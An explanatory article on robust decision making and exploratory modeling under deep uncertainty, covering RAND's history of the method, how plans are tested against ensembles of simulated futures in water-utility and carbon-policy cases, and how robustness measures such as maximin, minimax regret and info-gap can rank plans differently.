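# Robust decision making and exploratory modeling: testing plans against many possible futures

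## Planning when the future cannot be forecast

Robust decision making is a family of methods for choosing among plans when nobody can confidently forecast the conditions the plans will face. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American nonprofit research institute, developed much of it from the early 1990s onward, including Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes. Analysts use a computer to simulate how a plan, such as a list of investments or a set of operating rules, would perform in hundreds or thousands of futures. Each future is a complete set of assumptions about everything the planner does not control, such as rainfall, prices, population or the behaviour of other governments. The whole set of futures is called the ensemble. The analysts use the results to work out in which futures the plan fails and whether a different plan would hold up better.

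Robust decision making addresses the general question of whether people can find out if a plan is safe to adopt when they cannot predict what it will do. Water agencies face this question when they commit money to reservoirs and treatment works for a climate that no one has yet observed, and people face it when an AI system writes a plan whose effects its readers cannot foresee. Instead of relying on a forecast, the RAND researchers propose searching for the conditions that would make the plan fail, then having people judge whether to accept those conditions.

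### Deep uncertainty and ordinary risk

Planners call the hardest version of this situation deep uncertainty. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) defines it as a condition in which the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, the model that connects actions to consequences, the probabilities of different conditions, or the importance of their goals. A shorter RAND definition, in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013), leaves out the goals. The longer definition is more useful because two parties can agree on the hydrology and the odds but still want different plans if one cares most about cheap water and the other about wetlands.

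A bet on a six-sided die is ordinary risk. The next throw is unknown, but everyone agrees on how a die works and on the chance of each face, so a gambler can calculate what the bet is worth. In the introduction to *Uncertainty in Climate Change Research*, the volume that contains Lempert's chapter, Mearns, Forest and colleagues (2025) add that the gambler may not know how many sides the die has, which is a source of uncertainty in addition to the randomness of the throw.

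The future of the Antarctic ice sheet is an example of deep uncertainty. Scientists do not agree on the thresholds at which parts of it would collapse, or on when that might happen, and sea level rise depends on both. A town deciding how high to build a sea wall therefore has no agreed odds to work with, and its residents may also disagree about how much a view, a beach or a rare flood matters. Research can reduce some of this uncertainty, but Mearns and colleagues point out that some of it is irreducible, such as the climate's internal variability, and that much of the rest will remain when the decision has to be made.

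### Starting from a forecast or starting from a plan

Most formal decision analysis begins with a forecast. Analysts use the evidence to form a best estimate, or a single probability distribution over possible futures, then rank the options against it. In the textbook version, plan *i* has value *u*ᵢⱼ in future *j*, which has probability *p*ⱼ, and the best plan has the largest expected value, Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*u*ᵢⱼ. The RAND researchers call this "predict-then-act". Lempert also calls it "agree-on-assumptions", because people can use the ranking to settle an argument only if they already accept the same probabilities.

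In a hypothetical case, a town can build either a reservoir, worth 100 if the coming decades are wet and nothing if they are dry, or a recycling plant, worth 60 either way. A hydrologist who puts the chance of wet decades at 70 percent values the reservoir at 70 and recommends it. A colleague who puts the chance at 50 percent values it at 50 and recommends the plant. Both apply the expected-value formula correctly, but the town cannot use it to decide which estimate to accept.

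Lempert and colleagues grant that predict-then-act works well where predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. Elsewhere, they say, the parties may argue over projections and never act, or they may trust one projection and adopt a plan that fails when events depart from it. Lempert adds that opponents of a policy can attack the forecast behind it without engaging with the policy, even when the policy is sounder than the forecast. He also thinks that relying on prediction leads analysts to focus on whatever they can predict, which may not be what matters most to the decision.

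The alternative is to run the analysis backward. Analysts start with a plan, often one already proposed, and run a model many times to find the circumstances in which the plan would miss its goals or do worse than another plan. In the town's case, they would report that the reservoir is the better choice only if the chance of wet decades exceeds 60 percent. The hydrologists still disagree, and someone still has to judge whether the chance is that high. But they no longer need to settle on a number, and two people whose estimates are 65 and 90 percent can stop arguing because both estimates are above 60. The town might also look for a third project that does tolerably well in both climates, an option it would not have found by ranking the original two.

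RAND applied this reasoning in 2007, when Congress was debating whether to renew the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Under the act, passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the federal government guaranteed insurers against losses from very large attacks. Legislators wanted to know whether it cost taxpayers money or saved it. The answer depended partly on how much a future Congress would compensate uninsured property owners. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had no way to represent this uncertainty, so they assumed no compensation and concluded that the act would be costly.

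The RAND team ran its model over thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain inputs, letting compensation range from nothing to all of the uninsured losses. Lempert and colleagues report that whether the act saved money depended most on the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover and the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, about twice the losses of September 11. With almost any compensation above zero, the two agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion.

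Congress renewed the act. The RAND team says its analysis played a significant part in the debate, but the vote alone does not establish that. The case does show that the official result depended on a single assumption, which many people regarded as unrealistic, and that the team could expose this without forecasting what any Congress would do. The analysis still relied on some forecasts. The team used an insurance-risk firm's estimates of the likelihood of attacks as a reference point and asked how far the true likelihood would have to differ from them to change the answer.

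### The Falklands episode

All of this relies heavily on computer models that no one trusts to predict. RAND's researchers had argued over this problem since the early 1980s, when the institute was putting much effort into combat simulations meant to inform decisions about weapons and strategy. In April 1982 Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands, and a British task force sailed for the South Atlantic a few days later. The forces on both sides were public knowledge, and the voyage left weeks for analysis. Researchers who distrusted the simulations challenged the colleagues who advocated them to predict how the war would go.

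The advocates would not stand behind their models' predictions, and said the models were meant to provide "insight" instead. The sceptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody would defend the predictions.

Lempert, telling the story decades later, thinks the sceptics should instead have asked whether the models, and the process of using them, could help the British decide better which forces to bring and how to use them. The British won, but an Argentine anti-ship missile attack proved unexpectedly effective. A planner who had explored what such missiles might do could have acted on the results without knowing the odds of a hit. In Lempert's view, the commanders did not need a probability distribution over chosen outcomes, and even a perfect one would not have been enough for them to decide what to bring.

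That reply is fair but incomplete, because the sceptics could also have asked how anyone would know that a model had helped. The RAND statistician James Hodges took up this question in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (1991). He called a model "bad" if data contradict it, if it is grossly implausible in something it purports to represent, or if data neither support nor refute it. He put most military combat models in this class. He argued that such a model shows only the assertions its builders put into it, not the actual situation. Any insight it yields, he thought, comes from making those assertions visible and prompting its user to learn something about the world.

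Hodges nevertheless found six legitimate uses for bad models, and one of them applies directly to testing plans. A RAND colleague had defended JANUS, a combat simulation, by arguing that it restrained the advocates of exotic new weapons. In JANUS a weapon works as advertised and nothing goes wrong by accident, so conditions are easier than in real combat. A weapon that performs poorly in the simulation will therefore do worse in combat. If this argument is correct, a buyer can use JANUS to reject a weapon but not to justify buying one, since a weapon that does well in easy conditions may still fail in hard ones.

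This type of reasoning requires knowing, from evidence outside the model, in which direction reality differs from the simulation. Hodges warned that this becomes harder to establish as a model grows more complicated, because its workings are harder to understand and more of its inputs are unknown. Likewise, if a plan fails in a simulator known to be easier than reality, that is strong evidence against the plan, but success there is much weaker evidence in its favor.

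### Consolidative and exploratory models

*Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992) introduced the terms still used in this debate, and it began with a fable. The Joint Chiefs of Staff commission an "almost ultimate" combat simulation. The best experts define it and include every factor that might matter, until the program has several million lines and needs hundreds of thousands of inputs. Setting up a case takes so long that the staff can run only a few. Then critics find unrealistic outputs, and someone discovers that a small change in one input greatly changes the result. The programmers revise the program repeatedly, but the project collapses, and work on a successor begins at once.

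Size alone does not explain the project's failure. Bankes pointed to simulations of airflow and nuclear explosions, which were very large programs written with fairly primitive tools and yet were enormously successful. The difference was that experiments could check their predictions. Nobody can run repeated experiments to test a combat model of a third world war. In other policy fields, the historical data are too thin, the theory is immature, or small errors in the inputs grow into large errors in the results. Partial checks, such as validating one component by experiment or predicting only the general character of a system's behaviour, narrow the uncertainty and are worth doing, but Bankes thought most policy models would still be unable to make detailed predictions. Modellers who cannot test their predictions tend to judge a model by its completeness instead, so they keep adding detail,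 which makes it look more realistic without making it more reliable.

In 1992 Bankes contrasted "predictive" models with "exploratory" ones. The journal article that followed, *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), contrasted exploratory models with consolidative ones. A consolidative model gathers the known facts about a system into one program for predicting its behaviour, and once experiments have confirmed the model, it can stand in for the real system. An exploratory model is used to work out what follows from many different sets of assumptions, none of which has a better claim to be true than the others. The two kinds differ more in how they are used than in their code. Lempert and colleagues note that analysts can often take a model that an agency built for forecasting and run it many times to look for weaknesses in a plan.

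One run of an exploratory model is therefore an experiment on the model, and it shows only what follows from one set of assumptions. Bankes thought that these conditional results could still be combined to produce knowledge. If a conclusion holds under every plausible set of assumptions, a planner can rely on it without knowing which set is correct. He compared the computer to a blackboard, a place to work through details too complicated to hold in the head. Writing an argument on a blackboard does not make it convincing, and he likewise wanted the reasoning in a policy study to withstand inspection apart from the program that helped produce it.

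Bankes conceded that an exhaustive search of plausible models is generally impossible. Analysts have to sample, and they use their own judgment to decide which uncertainties to investigate first. The resulting picture is imperfect but improves as they run more cases. A plan that passes its tests has therefore been shown to work only in the futures that analysts thought to include, and a planner can learn more from a single failure than from many successes.

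### How the field developed

Analysts wanted plans that hold up under several futures before computers made such planning practical. According to *RAND Corporation*, a historical page from INFORMS, the American society for operations research, RAND's work on Air Force spare parts began in the 1950s with expected values and later sought solutions that were robust across several scenarios. Lempert traces the habit of recommending one best answer from one best estimate to the 1950s and 1960s, when computing was too expensive for analysts to run more than a few calculations; by the 1990s they could run thousands.

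Lempert, Popper and Bankes combined several existing methods in a 2003 book, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Decision analysis supplied the comparison of options across possible states of the world, and scenario planning supplied the practice of considering several contrasting futures without ranking them by likelihood. They also drew on assumption-based planning, which RAND had devised to help the US Army rethink its plans after the Cold War. Its users read through a written plan for load-bearing assumptions, those whose failure would make the plan fail. Exploratory modeling let analysts do something similar by computer, over far more combinations of assumptions than a reader could hold in mind. The book also used XLRM, a checklist for framing a decision before any model runs, and it left the final choice to people, using the computer to inform their deliberation.

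Other groups had been working on the same problem, and the field became known as "decision making under deep uncertainty". Vincent Marchau, Warren Walker, Pieter Bloemen and Popper edited a handbook under that title in 2019, and Lempert's 2025 chapter updates the one he wrote for it. Three related methods often appear alongside robust decision making. Info-gap theory starts from a best estimate and measures how far the truth could differ from it before a plan no longer meets its requirements. Dynamic adaptive pathways set out sequences of actions in advance, with the conditions for switching from one to the next. Many-objective search uses algorithms to generate many candidate plans and show what each gives up on one goal to gain on another, so that analysts can test plans beyond those already proposed.

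## How a plan is tested against many futures

RAND divides a robust decision making analysis into five steps. First, the parties to the decision agree on what to examine. Analysts then run each plan in each future, look for the conditions under which the plans fail, and compare what each plan gives up on one goal to gain on another. Finally, they add plans or futures that the first round showed were missing, and start again. The analysis usually takes several rounds because people rarely know at the start which uncertainties matter or which plans deserve attention.

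### Framing the decision

Before anyone runs a model, the participants sort what they know and what they want into the four categories of XLRM. The table shows these categories for a hypothetical city of 40,000 people that draws its water from a single river.

| Letter | Meaning | Entries for the city |
|---|---|---|
| X | Uncertainties outside the city's control | Change in average river flow (30 percent less to 10 percent more); longest drought (1 to 6 years); population growth (0 to 2 percent a year); share of residents who accept payments to replace their lawns (5 to 40 percent); overrun in construction costs (0 to 80 percent) |
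| L | Levers the city can pull | Build a reservoir; build a recycling plant; drill wells; pay residents to replace lawns; raise water rates; restrict outdoor use in droughts |
| R | Relationships that turn uncertainties and levers into outcomes | A model of the river and the groundwater; a model of household demand; a model of the water department's finances |
| M | Measures of success | Share of years without restrictions (goal: nine in ten); average household bill; summer flow left in the river for fish |

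The boxes look much the same for a real utility. *Balancing supply and financial risks in water utility decision making under uncertainty* (Petagna, 2026) examines Tampa Bay Water, Florida's largest wholesale water supplier. Future demand and climate are uncertain. The levers include rate increases and programs to reduce demand, and the utility wants a reliable supply and sound finances. The simulator combines a water model with a financial one because a utility that persuades its customers to save water also sells less of it.

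People seldom state their concerns in this form. In an example from the Water Research Foundation's *Water Utility Framework* (2014), someone worries that long droughts will leave less river water for irrigation, so the utility will have to pump more groundwater, which will cost more as the water table falls. A facilitator would enter the drought under X, the extra pumping capacity under L, the link between use and the water table under R, and the available river water and the pumping cost under M. Participants can then see which part of the worry they disagree about.

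Some subjects include both a lever and an uncertainty. The city's payment for lawn replacement is a lever because the city decides whether to offer it, but the number of residents who will accept is an uncertainty. A planner's own competence can also be uncertain. In RAND's test of the long-range plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, Lempert and colleagues let the simulated agency fall short of its own targets for recycled water and groundwater.

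The framing also limits what the test can find. A factor that nobody lists keeps the same value in every run, and a plan that depends on it will look safer than it is.

### Building an ensemble without probabilities

Analysts need to set a range of values for each uncertainty. For river flow, they can consult gauge records, climate models, and tree rings, which record droughts from centuries ago. Participants who disagree about population growth do not have to agree on one figure, because the range can include both of theirs.

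Analysts then choose values from across each range, normally spreading them evenly. In a conventional probabilistic study, they would take more samples from the values they considered more likely. Because the even spread doesn't reflect likelihood, failing in 300 of 1,000 futures does not mean that a plan has a 30 percent chance of failing. If the city extended its range for river flow from 30 percent less to 50 percent less, the same plan would probably fail in more futures, even though neither the river nor the plan had changed.

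A full grid covers the ranges by combining every value of each factor with every value of the others. This works for small problems, such as 12 climate projections and three population projections, which make 36 futures. But each added factor multiplies the number of futures. Ten factors at five levels each make 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625 futures. At one minute per run, a single computer would need more than 18 years to test one plan, and even then the test would include only five values of river flow.

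Latin hypercube sampling spreads a much smaller number of runs evenly. To make 50 futures, analysts cut the range of each factor into 50 equal slices and take one value from each slice. They assemble the first future by drawing one value of each factor at random, cross those values off, and draw again until they have used every value once. In symbols, if factor *k* runs from *a*ₖ to *b*ₖ and the ensemble has *N* futures, the value of the factor in future *i* is

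*a*ₖ + (*b*ₖ − *a*ₖ)(πₖ(*i*) − *u*)/*N*,

where πₖ is a random shuffle of the numbers from 1 to *N*, with a separate shuffle for each factor, and *u* is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. With 50 runs the city would try 50 different river flows, 50 growth rates and 50 values of everything else.

The method covers the range of each factor evenly, but not necessarily their combinations. Suppose a plan fails only when three particular factors all fall in the worst fifth of their ranges. An ensemble of 50 futures would contain, on average, 0.4 such cases, so analysts would more likely than not miss the problem. With 1,000 futures, they could expect eight. Independent draws can also produce combinations that make no sense, which analysts may have to remove by checking each future against history or theory.

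### Running the plans and finding their weaknesses

The simulator then runs every plan in every future. Five plans and 1,000 futures give 5,000 runs, each stored as a database row with the name of the plan, the value of every uncertain factor, and the result on every measure. For example, one row might show that the reservoir plan avoided restrictions in 71 percent of years, at an average bill of $64 a month, in a future with 22 percent less river flow and 1.6 percent annual growth. Analysts can also store results that explain a failure, such as unmet demand by type of customer or the lowest flow left in the river.

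All the plans face the same futures, so analysts can compare them future by future. In the notation used earlier, the regret of plan *i* in future *j* is maxₖ *u*ₖⱼ − *u*ᵢⱼ, the gap between its value and that of the best plan on the list. The runs are independent, so analysts can easily divide them among many computers. Building a believable simulator often costs more than running it, and many organisations cannot afford to build one. By July 2026 the Water Utility Climate Alliance had published a beginner's guide to deep uncertainty, according to WaterISAC's *New Reports Help Utilities Prepare for Climate Hazards and other Future Uncertainties* (2026).

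Once the database exists, analysts search it for what the failures have in common, often with scenario discovery algorithms. Colorado Springs Utilities, one of two pilots for the Water Research Foundation guide, tested its system against tens of thousands of futures. With the infrastructure it planned to build, the system was generally reliable regardless of demand as long as the rivers supplying it carried more than about 103,000 acre-feet a year on average. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) Below 95,000 acre-feet, the system performed poorly under every demand projection. The other risks on the utility's long list could decide the outcome only when the average flow was between those two figures. The most important of these was a cut in the water the city diverts from the Colorado River.

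The Inland Empire Utilities Agency's 2005 plan relied on raising groundwater use by 75 percent and recycled water use by 600 percent, and it ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures. The agency counted the plan as failing if the combined cost of carrying it out and of any shortages was at least 20 percent above the original estimate. It failed in about 120 of the futures. Costs were high when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10 percent, less of the rain soaked into the aquifers, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected.

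RAND then tested revised plans in the same 200 futures. One plan began with the same steps as the 2005 plan but added a review of supply and demand every five years and corrected any large gap, which reduced the failures to about 30. Adopting every improvement on the list at once would have removed nearly all the failures, but that plan was the hardest to carry out. The agency chose regular reviews with more recycling and more storage of surplus water for dry years, a plan that failed in 25 futures. Lempert and colleagues ranked the plans by difficulty because they had no better data on what the improvements would cost. The managers could therefore see how much each step reduced vulnerability, but they had to judge whether it was worth the effort.

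Sometimes no plan on the list is good enough. In the guide's other pilot, New York City's water department compared four additions to its existing plans in 252 futures: a larger Catskill Aqueduct, changes in operation, extra supply, and all three together. Even with these additions, the department might not meet its long-term reliability goals. This result was preliminary because the analysts could not represent extreme storms and droughts well. The guide still suggests that the department consider a wider range of options, which would mean returning to the first step.

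### Where the plans come from

The first plans usually come from outside the analysis. An agency already has a plan, or rival groups have publicly proposed several. Experts can add others, and often suggest repairs once the weaknesses are known. Analysts sometimes begin instead with a range of very simple plans, such as only building or only conserving, and combine the promising ones. They can also compute the best set of investments for each of many futures. Investments that appear in most of those sets are good candidates to make first, and the rest can wait.

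All of these methods require someone to think of a plan's parts and roughly how to combine them. Many-objective evolutionary search automates the combining. For the city, an analyst would describe a plan as a list of numbers: the size of the reservoir, the capacity of the recycling plant, the storage level at which restrictions begin, and the yearly increase in rates. The algorithm starts with perhaps 500 random lists and simulates each one. It then compares them by dominance. One plan dominates another if it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. For example, a plan dominates its rival if it costs less, causes fewer shortages and leaves more water for fish, but not if it costs less and causes more shortages.

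The algorithm discards dominated plans and combines the survivors into new ones, for example by taking the reservoir from one and the restriction rule from another. It also changes a number slightly in some of the new plans. After many generations, it produces a set of plans in which none beats any other on every goal. People still have to choose among them, and the choice gets harder as goals are added, because a plan that does badly on most goals can survive by doing well on one.

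Analysts commonly run this search under their best estimate of future conditions, then test the resulting plans against the full ensemble. This saves computing, since searching the full ensemble with 500 plans per generation, 1,000 futures and 200 generations would take 100 million runs. But the algorithm may discard a plan that is slightly worse under the best estimate and holds up much better in other futures. It also keeps plans that score well because of a mistake in the simulator.

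In *Multichoice Modeling*, Kozlova, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) object that robust decision making examines thousands of futures but usually only a handful of plans. In their method, analysts list the separate choices that make up a plan, record which choices permit or exclude others, and sample combinations of choices and uncertain conditions together. The aim is more to learn which choices matter, and when, than to find the best combination.

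One of Kozlova and colleagues' cases was Hyperion Robotics, a Finnish firm that prints concrete construction elements. When they varied one input at a time, the price of concrete seemed to affect unit cost the most. But the firm could use the cheapest concrete only if it bought both a new mixer and a new pump. They measured the influence of the choice of material on unit cost with a sensitivity index, which was only 3 percent across all combinations of upgrades but 92 percent among those that included the mixer and the pump. They therefore recommended buying the pump first, then the mixer, then switching to the cheapest concrete.

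That case varied only the choices, while their mortgage example also varied the future. A Finnish bank had offered a loan with fixed monthly payments and an interest rate tied to the 12-month market rate. The researchers simulated eight versions of the contract in normal times and in a crisis of high rates. A loan with a fixed term, tied to the three-month rate, did well in both. A loan with fixed monthly payments, also tied to the three-month rate, was the cheapest in normal times but among the worst in a crisis. The bank had presented neither version as an alternative.

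Testing every combination of choices is easy with eight mortgage contracts but gets much harder in larger problems. To compare complete plans, Kozlova and colleagues recommend 100 × (number of permitted combinations) × (number of uncertain factors + 1) runs. That comes to 1,600 runs for the mortgage, but more than a billion for a problem with twenty independent yes-or-no choices and ten uncertain factors. Smaller samples can still show which few choices matter most, so for large problems the method seems better suited to narrowing the list of plans, and the remaining plans would still need a stress test.

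### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

Robalino and Lempert (2000), in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, followed the procedure from framing to the search for counterexamples. They asked whether governments should tax carbon, subsidise low-emission technology, or do both to cut greenhouse gas emissions. In standard economic theory, a tax is more efficient unless markets fail, and a subsidy may pay people to adopt technology that is not worth its cost. The case for a subsidy is that early users also benefit others by bringing down the price and showing how well the technology works, but nobody knew how large those benefits would be.

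The four plans compared were doing nothing, a tax, a subsidy, and both together. The tax started at $100 per ton of carbon and rose by 5 percent a year. It fell back to $100 if the world economy shrank, since a government would probably not keep raising it in a recession. The tax also could not exceed the estimated damage from emissions. The subsidy covered 40 percent of the cost of low-emission technology. It ended for good once that technology had half the market, or after 15 years if the technology had not reached a fifth of the market.

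The simulator was an agent-based model, a program that represents many individual decision makers and lets the overall outcome emerge from their choices. Each agent was a producer that needed energy and chose among high-emission technology such as coal plants, medium-emission technology such as gas, and low-emission technology such as renewables or new nuclear power. It valued each option at roughly

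performance^α × cost^(α−1) − λ × (uncertainty about performance and cost),

where α sets how much the agent cares about performance relative to cost, and λ is its aversion to risk. Agents differed in both respects. They learned about unfamiliar technology by asking a random sample of other agents who had used it. The cost of a technology fell with use, as *C* = *C*₀*N*^(−β), where *N* is the number of units adopted so far. When β is 0.2, each doubling of use cuts the cost by about 13 percent. Every agent that adopted a technology thus made it cheaper and better known, which could persuade others to follow.

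The model had more than 40 parameters. Robalino and Lempert took ranges for them from published research where they could, and imposed three conditions on the results. A future had to reproduce the technologies' market shares in 1995 and the emissions and energy use of the time, and no technology could grow from 1 to 50 percent of the market in less than 20 years. They then used a genetic algorithm, an evolutionary search of the kind described above, to look for varied sets of inputs that met these conditions, and found 1,611. The need to match historical data ruled out some futures, such as those in which agents hardly differed in what they expected of new technology. But across the 1,611 futures, annual carbon emissions in 2045 still ranged from about 3 billion to 92 billion tons.

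Doing nothing and using the subsidy alone were consistently worse than the other two plans, so the rest of the analysis compared the tax alone with the tax and subsidy combined. Robalino and Lempert narrowed the uncertainties to five: how fast the cost of low-emission technology fell, how much agents learned from one another, how averse they were to risk, how much their preferences differed, and how much damage climate change did. They varied these over a grid and held everything else at its average. They calculated each plan's regret in terms of world economic output from 1995 to 2045.

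When all the agents had the same preferences, the tax alone did better than the combined plan. As preferences diverged, the combined plan soon overtook it, because a varied population includes some agents who are nearly ready to adopt the new technology. A tax raises costs for everyone, while a subsidy goes to the agents most willing to switch, whose experience then helps the rest. The combined plan also gained when risk aversion was low, because the subsidy sped up adoption cheaply, and when it was high, because a few bad early experiences could otherwise stall adoption for years. The tax alone did relatively better at intermediate levels of risk aversion.

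The tax alone was the better plan if costs fell little with use, agents learned little from one another and their preferences were alike. Elsewhere the combination was generally better. The combination was only slightly worse than the tax where the tax did better, but the tax was much worse where the combination did better. The combination therefore had low regret over most of the range and a smaller worst-case regret, so it was more robust by either measure. Robalino and Lempert calculated that a policymaker would prefer the combination if they saw at least about a one-in-three chance that the wider benefits of early adoption were important.

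These conclusions came from varying five factors, and they might not have held when others changed. So Robalino and Lempert used a genetic algorithm to search the full ranges of the parameters for counterexamples, examining about 5,000 points. Apart from the cases they already knew of, the tax alone did better when agents did not learn from one another at all, when they learned little and had identical preferences, or when energy costs had no effect on economic growth. In some other futures, usually those in which agents could switch technology cheaply, chance affected the results too much to tell the two plans apart. A search like this is a harder test than rerunning the cases that suggested the conclusions, though it cannot prove that no other exceptions exist.

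How far the result applies to real economies depends on their actual parameter values. There was some evidence on costs. A β of about 0.1 was enough to justify the subsidy when the population was varied and risk-averse, and the estimate for natural gas turbines was six times that. Robalino and Lempert had no data for setting the rate at which firms learn about technology, and they considered random sampling almost certainly a poor picture of how firms do so.

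## What counts as robust, and whether it favours cautious plans

In the carbon tax study, Robalino and Lempert compared regret in two ways, and the combination of a tax and a subsidy did better both times. Analysts cannot count on such agreement. They may have a thousand results for each plan and must reduce these to something they can rank. In the middle of the twentieth century, statisticians and economists devised several rules for doing this without probabilities. Two analysts who follow different rules can recommend different plans from the same results.

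### Ranking three plans in four futures

The table gives scores for the city's three hypothetical plans. A score could stand for net benefit in millions of dollars, and higher is better.

| Plan | Wet | Average | Dry | Severe drought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ambitious) | 100 | 90 | 60 | 5 |
| B (moderate) | 70 | 65 | 55 | 30 |
| C (cautious) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

As before, *u*ᵢⱼ is the score of plan *i* in future *j*. The statistician Abraham Wald's rule, often called maximin, is to choose the plan whose lowest score in any future, minⱼ *u*ᵢⱼ, is largest. The lowest scores are 5 for A, 30 for B and 40 for C, so the city would choose C. It would still choose C if A scored 1,000 in a wet climate, because only each plan's lowest score matters under this rule.

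Leonard Savage, another statistician, proposed comparing plans by regret instead, which is how far a plan's score falls below the best available score in the same future. His rule, minimax regret, is to choose the plan with the smallest maximum regret, maxⱼ (maxₖ *u*ₖⱼ − *u*ᵢⱼ). The best available scores in the four futures are 100, 90, 60 and 40. Plan A falls short only in a severe drought, by 35 points, while Plan C falls short by 60 in a wet climate. Plan B is never more than 30 points behind the best plan, so the city would choose B.

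The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise between optimism and pessimism. The analyst picks a weight α between 0 and 1 and ranks plans by

α maxⱼ *u*ᵢⱼ + (1 − α) minⱼ *u*ᵢⱼ.

When α is 0, this is Wald's rule. The city would choose C if α were below 0.25, B if it were between 0.25 and about 0.45, and A if it were higher. There is no obvious way to choose α. *rapid.robustness.metrics package*, a set of computer routines for calculating robustness, sets it to 0.5 by default, so an analyst who didn't change it would recommend A.

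Laplace's principle of insufficient reason is older and simpler. Planners with no grounds for thinking one future more likely than another treat all *N* of them as equally likely and choose the plan with the highest average score, (1/*N*) Σⱼ *u*ᵢⱼ. They would choose plan A, which averages 63.75, compared with 55 for B and 40 for C. This is an expected-value calculation with equal probabilities, so it relies on a single set of odds, which the other rules were meant to avoid.

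Starr's domain criterion, from the 1960s, does not require analysts to settle on one set of probabilities for the futures. They consider every possible set, meaning every list of numbers *p*ⱼ that are at least zero and add up to 1. For each set, they find the plan with the highest expected value, Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*u*ᵢⱼ. They then choose the plan that wins under the largest share of the sets, measured by volume. Plan A wins under 81 percent of them, B under 16 percent and C under 3 percent. Some analysts, including McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) in *Robustness Metrics*, use the name for what most of the field calls a satisficing measure.

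Satisficing measures go back to Herbert Simon, who pointed out in 1956 that decision makers often look for an option that meets their requirements instead of the best possible one. The analyst sets a goal *g* and counts the share of futures in which *u*ᵢⱼ ≥ *g*. If the goal is 60, A meets it in three of the four futures, B in two and C in none, so the city would choose A. If the goal is 35, C meets it in every future and the other plans each miss it once, so the city would choose C. No goal puts B alone in first place. The count also leaves out the size of a failure. With a goal of 35, A's score of 5 in a severe drought counts the same as a score of 34 would.

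| Measure | What the analyst compares | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | Lowest score | 5 | 30 | 40 | C |
| Savage | Largest regret (smaller is better) | 35 | 30 | 60 | B |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | Average of highest and lowest scores | 52.5 | 50 | 40 | A |
| Laplace | Average of all scores | 63.75 | 55 | 40 | A |
| Domain criterion | Share of probability assignments | 81% | 16% | 3% | A |
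| Satisficing, goal 60 | Share of futures that meet the goal | 75% | 50% | 0% | A |
| Satisficing, goal 35 | Share of futures that meet the goal | 75% | 75% | 100% | C |

The preferred plan depends on the choice of futures as well as the choice of rule. If the ensemble contained three severe droughts instead of one, the averages would be about 44 for A, 47 for B and 40 for C, so B would rank first under Laplace's rule. Repeating a future makes no difference under the rules of Wald and Savage, but adding a single future more extreme than the others can determine which plan ranks first.

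### Info-gap robustness

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory. Its users also set a goal *g*, but they measure robustness as a distance from a best guess, *x*₀. The robustness of plan *i* is the largest distance *h* for which *u*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ *g* at every point *x* within *h* of *x*₀.

Suppose a city wants to keep its average water bill below a set limit. Its hydrologists' best guess is that the river's flow will fall by 10 percent, but the fall could be anywhere from 0 to 40 percent. A small plan meets the goal if flow falls by less than 16 percent. A large plan, which includes an expensive recycling plant, meets it if flow falls by more than 8 percent, because in a wetter future customers would pay for an idle plant. The small plan has an info-gap robustness of 6 percentage points and the large plan only 2, so the city would choose the small plan by this measure. Yet the large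 plan meets the goal across 80 percent of the range, compared with 40 percent for the small plan. If the best guess had been a fall of 20 percent, the small plan would have missed the goal even if that guess was right, and the large plan would have had a robustness of 12 percentage points.

The main objection to info-gap theory is that its search goes outward from a guess about the future and stops at the first failure, so it ignores how a plan would do farther away. McPhail and colleagues left info-gap out of their comparison of measures because it assesses robustness only near an expected future, which they consider unsuitable for deep uncertainty. Moshe Sniedovich, the theory's most persistent critic, argues that if the guess is likely to be badly wrong, a result that holds only near it is likely to be badly wrong too. Distance from the guess is also hard to define when several things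 are uncertain. The analyst has to decide how many percentage points of river flow equal one more year of drought, and McPhail and colleagues note that the method assumes uncertainty grows at the same rate for all the factors.

Ben-Haim's defenders reply that no better estimate is available, and that it is useful to know how wrong the best estimate could be before a plan stops working. Some uncertainties also have no natural limit, so there may be no full range to search. Both points are reasonable when the parties share a starting point. A city whose engineers and residents all accept the 10 percent figure learns something from the distance of 6 points. When the parties disagree about the best guess, they could repeat the calculation from each side's guess, but in the example they would still disagree, because a guess of 10 percent leads to the small plan and a guess of 20 percent leads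 to the large one.

### Regret depends on the list of plans

A plan's regret depends partly on which other plans are on the list, whereas its lowest score and its average depend only on its own results. Suppose a developer asks the city to consider a fourth plan, D, which scores 140 in a wet climate and 10 in each of the other futures. Nobody following Savage's rule would choose D, because it falls 80 points short of A in the average future. But D raises the best available score in a wet climate from 100 to 140, so the largest regret rises to 40 for A, 70 for B and 100 for C. The city now chooses A instead of B.

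An opponent of ambitious building could use the same tactic in reverse by replacing D with plan E, an emergency supply that scores 100 in a severe drought and 0 otherwise. The largest regrets would then be 95 for A, 70 for B, 60 for C and 100 for E, so the city would choose C. Adding the right fourth plan can make any of the three original plans come first, even though the city rejects the fourth plan each time.

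Decision theorists regard this as a serious defect. They generally want a choice between two options to stay the same when someone adds a third that nobody picks, a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Savage's rule violates it. One defence of the rule is that D is relevant. If the city could have earned 140 in a wet climate, then A does forgo 40 points, and residents may well complain about it later. That defence works only if D is a real option, not a plan with an invented score or one that the city could never have financed.

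Analysts can limit the problem by using a computer search to find the best plan the city could carry out in each future, and measuring regret from that. The reference point then depends on the simulator and the levers in the framing, and less on which plans people happened to propose. Analysts can also measure each plan against a fixed benchmark, such as current policy. In either case, readers need to see the full list of plans and which one scores best in each future. They can check the result by removing the plans that nobody intends to choose and recalculating the regrets.

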